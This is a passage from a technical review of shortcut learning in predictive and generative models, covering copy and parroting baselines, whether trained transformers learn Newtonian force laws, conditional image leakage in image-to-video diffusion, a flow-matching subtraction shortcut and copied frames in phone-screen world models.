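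In this model, whether the examples switch to the core feature depends on how many of them contribute to each update. With full-batch training, which uses the whole dataset at every step, the core feature becomes the better strategy only after more than half of the examples have adopted it, and the population ends up using the shortcut. With mini-batches, small random samples of the dataset, some batches happen to contain mostly examples that use the core feature. Li and colleagues prove that the population then ends up using the core feature.

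These theorems rest on the strong assumptions that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two features and that every example is fitted by one of exactly two strategies. The experiments agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still grouped by colour, while after mini-batch training they grouped by digit. Test accuracy rose only from 97.10% to 98.06%, and the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training set. Mini-batches are also standard practice, and most reported shortcuts arose in networks trained with them.

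### Whether better inputs help

The proofs above cover linear predictors, very wide networks and simplified models of training. For ordinary networks, whose features change during training, the evidence comes from experiments, which suggest that adding informative inputs will often not be enough to prevent copying.

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training photograph, using the same position and colour for every photograph in a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 15.56% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. The altered photographs had lost almost no information, since a network trained on the originals could still classify 99.5% of them. But even a network that had already learned from the originals reached the same poor solution after further training on the altered images.

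Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, found similar behaviour in a predictive network, which had learned to turn the words of an instruction into coordinates. Their world model received an image of coloured shapes on a table, an action, and an instruction such as to move the red block to the left of the blue one, and predicted where the two objects would be. On whether the predicted positions showed the correct relation, the model scored 0.90 with the instruction and 0.27 without it, where guessing would score 0.25. When the researchers gave it a false instruction, its predictions matched the instruction 94.5% of the time and the actual scene 2.3% of the time.

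Wang and colleagues found that their model copied the instruction even when the action was fully informative. They scaled down the action signal to test whether the model copied because its other inputs were too weak to compete. On a measure where 1 means that the prediction follows the false instruction exactly, the model scored 0.975 with the full action and 0.986 with none. The score was already close to its maximum with the full action, so the test could hardly have detected an increase. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, a model that saw only the scene got the relation right 86% of the time, yet a model that also received the instruction followed false instructions every time.

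The copying depended on whether the instruction contained the answer. In Language-Table, a block-pushing environment, instructions name the objects but not the direction of movement, and the model did not copy them. When the researchers added a word for the direction, some copying appeared, but the movements were too small for a strong test.

Better inputs can help when they would reduce the error that the shortcut leaves. On the oscillator, copying leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, and a well-scaled velocity input lets training remove this error quickly. On the tabletop, the instruction already specified the relation the predictions had to show, so the image and the action could add little.

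Wang and colleagues conclude that "better features cannot prevent" the copying, which is slightly stronger than their results support. When they also trained the model to locate the objects in the current image, it could identify the relation from that image 86% of the time. Its predictions scored 0.93 with the instruction and 0.62 without it, so better features reduced the copying but did not stop it. When they removed the instruction from the predictor and used it only to choose between plans, the score was 0.88 with or without the instruction. Planning succeeded in 29% of trials, up from 14% for the original model, but this was no better than a simpler model that had never received instructions.

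## Accurate forecasts that do not contain the law of motion

A network can far outperform the copy predictor without having learned the law that governs the system's motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The network received the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals and learned to predict the next position.

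On new solar systems, the transformer had an R² above 0.9999. That number alone would mean little, because copying a planet's latest position has an R² of about 0.998, by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. But one step ahead, copying had about 6,000 times the transformer's squared error, which gives the transformer a skill score of 0.9998. After the transformer had run for 100 steps on its own predictions, copying's error was still about 1,000 times larger.

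Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later found the force that produces the ellipses,

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits. Accurate predictions of position are compatible with either kind of knowledge.

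### The inductive bias probe

A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the examples allow several. Vafa and colleagues designed a probe to find out which quantities a trained network generalises from when it sees only a few examples of a new task. They applied the probe to planetary motion.

1. Choose the state from which the law computes the future. Here it consists of six numbers, for the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.
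2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the correct answer is a different linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further on the new task.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new inputs and measure, for each pair of inputs, how much a copy's two answers differ on average.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state, and compare the results.

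For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the measure in step 4 is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²],

where m is a fine-tuned copy and E is the average over the 100 copies. The value is close to zero when the copies treat the two inputs alike. A network that generalises from the Newtonian state should treat the same pairs alike as the oracle does. The transformer did not. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

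An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why accurate forecasts may not contain the law of motion. The state in Othello is the arrangement of pieces, and a transformer trained on records of games nearly always predicted a legal move. Vafa and colleagues scored how well fine-tuned copies of the transformer distinguished different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The score was 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves. Predicting a plausible next move mainly requires knowing which moves are legal, and the network seems to have generalised from that more than from the board.

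A network can do poorly on the probe and still have learned something about the state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer to report which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the earlier training on games.

### Predicting the force

A more direct test is to have the network predict the force itself. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the planetary transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. They divided the forces on each orbit by the magnitude of the largest, so the correct answers did not depend on any masses. The network's predictions were still poor, even though the correct answer on a nearly circular orbit like Earth's is an arrow of almost constant length that always points at the sun.

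Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) quantified a similar failure in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a transformer of about the same size on systems with one planet, then gave it 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for the right direction and averages 0 for random directions. The average over eight planets and two sampling rates was 0.337. Giving positions relative to the star and adding a loss on how the network's internal representation changes over time raised it to 0.544, though that figure comes from a single training run.

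Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the force. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find the law that its predictions followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. The oracle in this test only looked up the two most similar states in its training data, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions on all five samples.

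One objection is that a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, since light and heavy planets follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals their mass ratio. The formula for this transformer was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

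The results describe what the network does after fine-tuning. While predicting positions, it might compute something equivalent to the force, but in a form that is hard to recover with a little more training. Even then, it would be of little use to a scientist who wanted to apply what it had learned to a new problem.

### How much of the past the network sees

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from design choices. They used a simpler task with one planet, a fixed sun of constant mass and a single time step, and varied how the network represents positions, how many positions it sees, and how much noise those positions contain.

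Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network with such inaccurate positions cannot compute distances reliably, let alone an inverse-square force. But the network predicted orbits accurately, so it must have had better information about position in some other form.

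In experiments on sine waves, the map improved with more training data and got worse with more bins. According to the formula Liu and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get a map of the same quality.

Feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to accumulating errors. When the network ran on its own outputs, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network more robust to these errors. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins at every training set size tested.

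Neither change was enough to produce a precise representation of the force. That appeared only when Liu and colleagues limited the network to fewer past positions. With 100 positions, linear readouts from inside the network had an R² of about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. With two positions, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results.

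A few constant numbers describe an ellipse, so a network given a long history of positions can fit the planet's orbit and continue along it without computing any force. In these simulations, even the slowest planet completes an orbit in 89 steps, so 100 positions cover the whole curve.

Two positions show no such curve. They do give the planet's location and approximate velocity, and for a small time step Δt the next position is roughly

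r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) − GM·Δt²·r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. This has the same form as the oscillator rule: extend the last velocity, then add the pull. A network that sees only two positions has to learn some local rule of this kind, because it has nothing else to predict from.

The networks given a longer history made better forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than estimating a velocity from two. Anyone who chose between these networks by forecast error would therefore pick the one that represents the force less precisely.

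It is less clear that the short-past network had learned Newton's law. A readout shows that the network encodes the force, but not that it uses it to make predictions. The sun's mass was the same in every example, so the data contained no information about how the force depends on that mass. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied tenfold, so the network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to estimate the strength of the pull.

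### Repeating an earlier stretch

Curve fitting at least extracts something general about orbits. A network with a long visible past can also get by with copying an earlier part of it, which Zhang and Gilpin call context parroting. They turned the strategy into a simple algorithm with no training. Given the values x₁ to x_L, it takes the last D of them and compares them with every earlier run of D values, leaving out those that end within the last D points. It finds the closest match by Euclidean distance. If that match ends at position s, the forecast is

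x̂(L+k) = x(s+k), for k = 1, 2, …, L − s,

and the algorithm then repeats the same stretch for as long as necessary.

Unlike the copy predictor, parroting follows the motion, so its skill score can be close to 1, as with the oscillator copied from one cycle back. But parroting depends on the system returning to earlier states. For a rocket that only climbs, every copied height is at or below the current one, so repeating the last value is at least as accurate.

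Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with time-series foundation models, which train on large collections of data from many fields and then forecast new series without further training. They tested both on 135 chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every Lyapunov time. Each method saw 512 points, about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next ten Lyapunov times. The table gives results with 0.1% noise added to the data. Valid prediction time is how long a forecast stays close to the truth.

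| Method | Valid prediction time, in Lyapunov times | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time |
|---|---|---|
| Context parroting | 2.17 | 0.233 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.440 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 |

Parroting also needed about a million times less computation than Chronos. Its lead was smaller with 10% noise, at 1.04 Lyapunov times compared with 0.89 for both Chronos and TimesFM. On measurements from coupled electronic circuits, it had the lowest absolute error, 0.083 compared with 0.111 for Chronos. Two foundation models slightly outperformed it on simulated turbulence.

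A model can lose to parroting without copying its input. Chronos often copied, but TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt tended to drift towards the average and underestimate the oscillations. Zhang and Gilpin attribute part of the difference to the loss function. TimesFM and Time-MoE train with squared error, which rewards predicting the average when the future is uncertain, while Chronos trains with cross-entropy over discrete values. Chronos also beat parroting when the input was short, so it must also use other strategies, such as continuing a local trend.

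Parroting becomes more accurate with more context, at a predictable rate. A chaotic system stays within a region called its attractor, whose dimension d can be fractional. As the context length L grows, the visible past fills the attractor more densely, and the distance to the nearest earlier match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d). The one-step error shrinks at the same rate, so on a two-dimensional attractor, four times as much context halves the error. Across the chaotic systems, the measured rates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the predicted ones.

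Other researchers had found the same kind of power law when language models forecast time series. Zhang and Gilpin found that an algorithm that only looks up and copies improves in the same way, which removes much of the support for concluding that language models use the extra data to work out the governing equations.

Copying fails when similar stretches have different continuations. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a wave that first grows and then shrinks. The latest part of the shrinking wave resembles an early part of the growing one, so a model that copies what followed the earlier part predicts that the wave will grow again. Chronos made this mistake, while Chronos-Bolt did much better by relying mainly on recent values.

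### Testing for a learned law

The easiest test is to compare the model with copying baselines, which should include parroting as well as repeating the last value. According to Zhang and Gilpin, a foundation model that cannot beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the system's physics. Beating parroting is weaker evidence of having learned the physics, because a network might do so by combining copying with trend-following or curve fitting. Vafa and colleagues compared their transformer with the latest position and with each orbit's average position, but not with parroting. Their simulated planets retrace the same ellipses, so it remains unclear how accurate a forecast copied from an earlier lap would have been.

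Long rollouts, in which the model runs on its own outputs, expose errors that do not show up in one-step forecasts, such as the missing spring in the oscillator. Rollouts are harder to interpret in chaotic systems, where even a nearly perfect law eventually gives the wrong positions, so researchers check whether the forecast has the right long-run statistics. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that Chronos-2, a successor to Chronos, made reasonable short forecasts of chaotic systems but did not preserve the shape of the attractor.

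Parroting can also do well on such statistics. In forecasts of more than 300 Lyapunov times, its fractal dimensions had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for DynaMix, a foundation model built for dynamical systems. But a parroted forecast eventually repeats exactly, and *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that parroting cannot produce true chaos. With enough context, the test may end before the repetition starts.

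Physical checks on a rollout can also miss errors. Christou and colleagues point out that a predicted pendulum can keep its energy constant at the wrong amplitude, or trace the right curve at the wrong speed. In their planetary forecasts, angular momentum drifted more in the model with the smallest position error, 0.063 square astronomical units, than in a model with three times that error, so accuracy and conservation need to be measured separately.

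Changing a parameter, such as a mass or the strength of gravity, makes copying less useful because the old trajectories no longer show the right motion. *ALDER* (2026) gives an example of two equations that fit the same trajectories equally well at one mass, so only an experiment at a different mass shows which is wrong.

How far a result carries over depends on the parameter values in the training data. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) derives a bound for the case where the one-step rule depends linearly on gravity g. If the training values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the squared error in the learned rule at a new value g* is at most

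1 + (g* − μ)²/σ²

times the average squared error on the training values. At three standard deviations from the mean this factor is 10. If all the training data share one value of gravity, σ is zero and there is no bound. A failure at a new value may then mean only that the data did not determine the law. The network also needs some way of finding out the new value, either as an input or from the visible past.

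The test has to measure something that the parameter affects. When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without retraining, the average cosine for their best model fell from 0.544 to 0.413. But doubling the mass changes only the strength of the force at a given position, not its direction, so the cosine could not show whether the network had learned the role of mass.

*Noise Titration* (2026) found that foundation models forecast chaotic systems even less accurately when a parameter drifted or switched within the series. It interprets this as consistent with parroting. Any method that assumes a constant law would also do worse, so this result alone cannot show that the models were copying.

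An intervention gives a clearer comparison because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a test from simulated collisions between a disc and a movable pillar. The model first receives a demonstration that reveals how bouncy the objects are, their relative masses, or both. It then receives half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and must predict the next five seconds. Replaying the demonstration fails because the objects in the new scene start from different positions and velocities.

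For each new scene, the researchers computed one future under the demonstrated rule and another under a rule common in training. In an example with a rare rule, the predictions of an earlier model, MaNGO, followed the common rule more closely after the collision. When the researchers swapped the demonstration but kept the scene fixed, the predictions of their own model, RIFT, shifted in the correct direction in every valid case. RIFT's design favours this outcome because it infers a set of rule coefficients from the demonstration and holds them fixed during the forecast. The test shows that a model responds to evidence about the rule, but only for the kinds of rule that the researchers vary.

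*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, 2026) tested small models by changing gravity and other physical parameters to unseen values. Models with general physical structure built in responded correctly, while models of equal capacity without that structure did no better than chance.

Researchers can also address the weakness of readouts by intervening inside a network. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained the DreamerV3 world model on video of a frictionless pendulum. In three trained models, a search for a quantity that stayed constant over time found one close to energy, with correlations of 0.967 to 0.975. The same search reached 0.908 in an untrained model, so a high correlation is poor evidence of learning. In models trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy, the search found no comparable quantity.

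When the trained models ran on their own outputs, the energy-like quantity drifted. Bao then adjusted the latent at every step to move the quantity back towards its starting value, which reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5% in all three models. Holding randomly chosen quantities constant usually made the forecasts worse, with a median increase in error of 53.9%. This suggests that the energy-like quantity matters to the models' predictions, although some random choices worked better in one model.

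## Copying the visible frame in video prediction and generation

A network that predicts video has more to copy than one that predicts positions, because most of the next frame is usually already visible in the current one. An early warning came from research on human movement. In the 2017 comparison by Martinez and colleagues, repeating the last pose beat three published networks, by a wider margin for smoking than for walking. The table gives the errors for smoking, with the copy predictor listed as "zero velocity".

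| Method | 80 ms | 160 ms | 320 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | 1.66 | 1.95 | 2.35 | 2.42 |
| LSTM-3LR | 1.34 | 1.65 | 2.04 | 2.16 |
| SRNN | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.94 | 2.08 |
| Zero velocity | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| New network, all activities | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

At 80 milliseconds, the best published network had five times the error of copying. Each figure is an average over only eight test sequences, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The published networks were not even copying the pose they had just received, so their predictions jumped at the first frame.

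Martinez and colleagues therefore built a network that adds its output to the previous pose, an early model that outputs only changes. In networks trained on smoking alone, adding the previous pose and shortening the training horizon reduced the error at 80 milliseconds from 1.38 to 0.36. The final network, trained on all activities, beat copying at every horizon for walking and eating, but at none for smoking. Over two seconds, its predictions settled into an average pose, so its low short-term error did not mean that it could continue a movement.

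### Still pixels in the average

*A Survey on Future Frame Synthesis* (Ming, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides early video predictors into those that reused pixels from existing frames, typically the last one, and those that generated each new frame from scratch. Reusing pixels gives accurate short-term predictions but cannot easily show an object that enters the scene. Some of these models predict at most about 0.3 seconds ahead, where copying is hard to beat.

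The usual scores average over all the pixels in a frame, so the still pixels dominate. For example, a black frame of 100 by 100 pixels might have a white square of 10 by 10 in the middle, where black is 0 and white is 1. In the next frame, the square moves ten pixels left or right with equal probability.

| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Copy the last frame | 0.020 |
| Show an empty black frame | 0.010 |
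| Pick one side and show the square there | 0.010 |
| Show a grey square on both sides | 0.005 |

Copying the visible frame gets 98% of the pixels exactly right but misses the square's movement, which is the only change. Deleting the square from the copy halves the error. The prediction with the lowest error shows two grey squares, a picture that can never occur. Ming and colleagues describe the same effect in real video, where models trained on pixel errors average over the possible futures and produce blur.

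Doubling the area of the black background would halve all four errors without making the problem any easier. The skill scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 for any size of background, because the background cancels out of the ratio. But the grey squares still score highest, so comparing predictions with copying doesn't solve the problem of blur. Generative models solve it by producing one possible future instead of the average. They can also copy, though in a less obvious way.

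### Conditional image leakage

Diffusion and flow-matching models generate a video by removing noise in many small steps. In flow matching, engineers train the network on mixtures of a real video x₁ and random noise ε,

xₛ = (1 − s)·ε + s·x₁,

where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished video. The network receives xₛ and s, and its target is x₁ − ε, the direction from the noise to the video. Different pairs of noise and video can produce the same mixture, so the best possible network predicts the average direction over those pairs, as Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, explain. To generate a video, the program starts with fresh noise at s = 0 and repeatedly moves a small step in the predicted direction. Diffusion models weight the mixture differently, and many predict the noise or the clean video instead of the direction, but they also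 work from noisy to clean.

An image-to-video model receives a clean image as well, usually the first frame of the video it has to produce. Let x₀ be that image, repeated for every frame. The target then splits into two parts,

x₁ − ε = (x₀ − ε) + (x₁ − x₀).

At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, so the network receives both x₀ and ε and can compute the first part by subtraction. Only x₁ − x₀ depends on what happens in the video. If the pixels and the noise each have a variance of 1, and each pixel has a correlation of 0.99 with the same pixel in the given image, x₁ − x₀ makes up 1% of the target's variance. A network that always predicts a still video accounts for the other 99%.

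*Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that image-to-video diffusion models rely too much on the clean image when the noisy video carries little information. Some of the models studied in the paper accept a desired amount of motion as an input, and their videos always had less motion than requested. If the control were only imprecise, some videos would have had too much.

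To find where the motion was lost, Zhao and colleagues added noise to real videos and had the models estimate the clean video in a single step. At high noise levels, the estimates moved much less than the real videos. This test alone is not conclusive, because even a perfect model would lose some motion when its best single estimate averages over possible futures, as with the grey squares. The finished videos are stronger evidence, since each should show a single future with a normal amount of motion.

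Their first remedy needs no retraining. It skips the noisiest steps and starts generation at, for example, 96% of the full noise range. Starting much later, at 80%, spoiled the picture, because the training mixtures at that level contain traces of a real video and pure noise does not. Zhao and colleagues therefore start from the Gaussian distribution that best matches the training mixtures at the chosen level. If a mixture is α times the video plus σ times the noise, this distribution has the mean and variance

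α·E[X] and α²·V + σ²,

where E[X] is the average training video and V is the average variance of its pixels. They estimated both from 5,000 videos.

In the other remedy, Zhao and colleagues add noise to the conditioning image during training, with more of it when the video is noisier. This makes the image least reliable at the steps where copying it would help the model most. After training, the model receives the clean image. The table gives motion scores, which measure how far pixels move between frames, for three models given the same amount of further training.

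| Model | Further training only | Changed start | Noise on the image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamiCrafter | 31.68 | 50.08 | 72.32 | 73.92 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 9.60 | 20.64 | 20.96 | 21.44 |
| VideoCrafter1 | 62.72 | 65.12 | 64.80 | 66.7 |

Motion more than doubled for DynamiCrafter and Stable Video Diffusion, and their videos became statistically closer to real ones. With both remedies, DynamiCrafter's Fréchet Video Distance (FVD, lower is better) fell from 382.5 to 332.1. VideoCrafter1 hardly changed. It has less to copy because it receives only a compressed description of the image that leaves out detail, and Zhao and colleagues gave it weaker noise. These differences don't fully explain the result, however, because changing the start more than doubled the motion of the original VideoCrafter1, from 63.36 to 139.04.

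Further training without either remedy made two of the models more static. DynamiCrafter's score fell from 50.96 to 31.68 and Stable Video Diffusion's from 16.64 to 9.60. This fits the idea that training rewards relying on the image, although the new training videos may also have contributed.

Adding more noise to the image produces more motion, but the video then matches the image less closely. Motion scores count any movement, including the camera's. Zhao and colleagues note that Stable Video Diffusion, when asked for more motion, often moved the camera past stationary objects.

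### Attention to the first frame

*Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) looks for the cause in the network's attention weights, which set how much each part of the video draws on every other part. The researchers generated 50 videos with a text-to-video model, then gave the first frame of each, with the same text, to the matching image-to-video model. The resulting videos had less motion, and their later frames put much more attention on the first frame, especially during the first tenth of the generation steps.

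To test whether the extra attention caused the stillness, they subtracted a constant γ from the attention scores that linked later frames to the first one, but only in the early steps. With γ = 0.6, the first frame's weight relative to the other frames falls to 55% of its former value. Larger values of γ gave more motion, and negative values gave less. At about 0.6, the amount of motion and the pattern of attention were both closest to those of the text-to-video model.

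This adjustment raised scores on Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion from the VBench test suite, from 51.7 to 64.8 for Wan 2.2 and from 30.9 to 52.9 for CogVideoX-5B. Across four models, the score for video quality fell by at most 0.7 points from about 58. The size of the benefit is uncertain because a second measure of motion, from VideoScore, barely changed, rising from 2.83 to 2.84 for Wan 2.2 and from 2.90 to 2.92 for CogVideoX-5B.

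The adjustment changes no trained parameters, so these models must already have been capable of more motion than they produced. Engineers usually make an image-to-video model by further training a text-to-video model, which had apparently already learned how things move. Here the shortcut suppresses what the network has learned, whereas the network in the oscillator example never learns the dynamics. None of these measures compares the added motion with what would really happen next, so they can't be used to judge whether it is correct.

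### A flow that starts from the present frame

Some video predictors start from the present frame instead of noise. The present frame is already close to the next one, so generation needs fewer steps, as *Generative Video Bi-flow* (2025) reports. In the formulas, the present frame x₀ takes the place of ε, and x₁ is now the next frame:

xₛ = (1 − s)·x₀ + s·x₁, with the target x₁ − x₀.

This looks like a good target, because it contains only the change. But suppose the network also receives x₀ as a separate input, as image-to-video models do. Subtracting x₀ from the mixture gives xₛ − x₀ = s·(x₁ − x₀), and therefore

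x₁ − x₀ = (xₛ − x₀)/s.

Every term on the right-hand side is an input, so a network that subtracts and divides has zero loss at every s above 0 on any video, including one of random noise.

The formula is undefined only at s = 0, where it becomes 0/0. There the mixture is x₀, so the network has to use the present frame alone to predict the change. Generation always starts at s = 0, but training picks s at random between 0 and 1 and almost never picks exactly 0.

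Suppose the network outputs v at s = 0. A first step of size h leads to x₀ + h·v. The rule then gives (h·v)/h = v, so every later step repeats the first, and the final frame is x₀ + v. The prediction therefore depends entirely on the output at s = 0, which training never constrained. If v is zero, the network copies the present frame exactly, even though its training loss was perfect.

Real networks cannot divide accurately by very small numbers, so learning about motion still helps them somewhat. If a network can amplify differences by up to 100 times, the rule works for every s above 0.01, and only 1% of training examples require learning the dynamics.

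*Denoising Diffusion Bridge Models* (2023) arrives at almost the same expression from a different starting point, a noisy process that moves between two endpoints. As the noise shrinks to zero, the target becomes, up to sign, the mixture minus the visible endpoint, divided by the elapsed time. The network also receives that endpoint as an extra input.

One way to block the rule is to stop supplying x₀ separately. *FlowC2S* (Margaryan, Bammey and Sandor, 2026) describes a model of this kind, built to save memory and time. It flows from one chunk of video to the next, and its only video input is the mixture. On one test set, it reached an FVD of 129.20 in five steps. A model with the same base that starts from noise and also receives the earlier frames reached 134.13 in 40 steps and used about twice as much memory.

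Hiding x₀ keeps the network from using the formula, but the mixture of the two frames may still reveal the motion. In the mixture, a moving square appears at its old position with brightness 1 − s and at its new one with brightness s. Since the network knows s, it can usually tell the two positions apart and measure the displacement. Near s = 0, the new square is too faint to help much, so the network has to predict, but such values of s are again a small part of training. The good scores of Margaryan and colleagues suggest that their model learned to predict motion anyway, though they did not test for this shortcut.

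Adding noise to the starting point is more reliable. *SFBD-OMNI* (2025) does so in a model that restores damaged images. The model starts from a slightly noisy copy of the damaged image while still receiving the clean copy as an input. The paper's reason is that a path without randomness can lead to only one result, when several may be possible. In video, the same step also breaks the subtraction rule. With noise of size σ, the mixture and the target become

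xₛ = (1 − s)·(x₀ + σε) + s·x₁ and x₁ − x₀ − σε.

The network now has one equation with two unknowns, the change and the noise. It is possible to calculate how much this helps. Let δ be the typical size of the change in a pixel that the network cannot predict from x₀, and suppose that this change follows a Gaussian distribution. The lowest possible squared error at a given s is

δ²σ² / (s²δ² + (1 − s)²σ²),

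and its average over all s is (π/2)·σ·δ. Learning the dynamics makes δ smaller and so reduces the loss. Without noise, σ is zero and the loss is zero however large δ is.

A network that had to predict the change directly from x₀ would have a loss of δ². The loss that depends on the dynamics is only 1.6% of that when the noise is a hundredth the size of the change, and 157% when the noise is as large as the change, so a small amount of noise is not enough. Real videos need more noise than the formula suggests, because neighbouring pixels move together and a network can average over them to reduce the noise.

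The usual design starts from pure noise, which corresponds to σ = 1. *Efficient Video Prediction via Sparsely Conditioned Flow Matching* (2022) is an example, and it uses the past frames only as a condition. This design rules out the exact shortcut but still allows conditional image leakage, since at s = 0 the change is only a small part of the target.

The formula also shows why engineers should not train σ to minimize this loss. The loss is proportional to σ, so training would shrink the noise towards zero and bring the shortcut back. Perera and colleagues note that the spread of a learned starting distribution tends to collapse when it is trained together with the flow.

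Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Source Distribution via Flow Reversal for Temporal Flow Matching*, avoid this by training in stages. They first train an ordinary flow from noise, then run it backwards on real videos to find the starting noise that leads to each frame. A separate network learns to predict the mean and spread of that noise from past frames, with a penalty that keeps the predicted distribution close to standard noise. Finally, they continue training the flow, using the predicted starting points. On KTH, a dataset of videos of people doing things like walking and boxing, FVD fell from 180.00 with standard noise to 44.76. They did not measure whether the gain came from better motion.

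Engineers can also add the noise along the path instead of at its start, as *FrameBridge* (2024) does in a model that turns still images into videos. Close to the starting image, the noise then outweighs the trace of the coming motion, so the network cannot read the motion directly from its input. Engineers can also set s to exactly 0 in a fixed share of the training examples. This tests the output that matters most, but with no noise at the start the network can give only one answer, and squared error makes that answer the average of the possible futures. Masking also blocks copying, for example by hiding the same patch in every frame (tube masking).

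### Models of phone screens

In an interactive world model, the next frame also depends on an action, so a copied frame doesn't reflect what the user or agent has done. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in software agents that operate phones. In earlier systems of this kind, the agent proposes several actions, such as taps and scrolls, and a world model generates the screen that would follow each one. Another model then uses these screens to choose the best action.

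Phone screens change much more abruptly than ordinary video. When Yu and colleagues moved the pixels of each frame to match the next one as well as possible, the remaining difference was 2.4 times as large for screens as for natural videos. Copying should therefore be a poor strategy, yet the generated screens often looked like the current one even when the real next screen belonged to another app. Yu and colleagues call this the identity shortcut.

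To measure it, they shrank each screenshot to a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and took the average absolute difference d between two screenshots. A prediction counts as an identity shortcut if it meets two conditions:

d(current, predicted) < 0.08 and d(current, predicted) < d(current, next).

One study sorted 2,500 real transitions by size, with small ones below 0.08 and large ones at 0.24 or more. It tested two world models, one that writes the next screen as web code and one that generates it as an image. As transitions got larger, the share of identity shortcuts rose for both models and the agents' success rates fell.

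The measure works best for large transitions, where a prediction that counts as a shortcut shows less than a third of the real change. For small transitions, a nearly correct prediction can also count as a shortcut, because it only has to change slightly less than the real screen did. A newly ticked box almost disappears at 64 by 64 pixels, so the measure barely distinguishes a correct prediction from a copy. It also misses errors that don't involve copying. For example, the model that writes web code often produced a plausible page that was not the one the action would open.

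It is less clear why the models copy here than in video, where most pixels stay the same from one frame to the next. Yu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on reusing visible content when the current screen gives little information about the next one, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Their remedy is to predict a latent of the next screen instead of its pixels, and to penalise predictions that resemble the current screen. Let ẑ be the predicted latent, z⁺ the latent of the real next screen, and N a set of wrong answers that includes the current screen. All the latents have length 1, so the product of two of them measures their similarity. The loss is

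L = −log [ exp(ẑ·z⁺/τ) / (exp(ẑ·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(ẑ·n/τ)) ],

where the sum runs over every n in N, and τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss separates similar latents.

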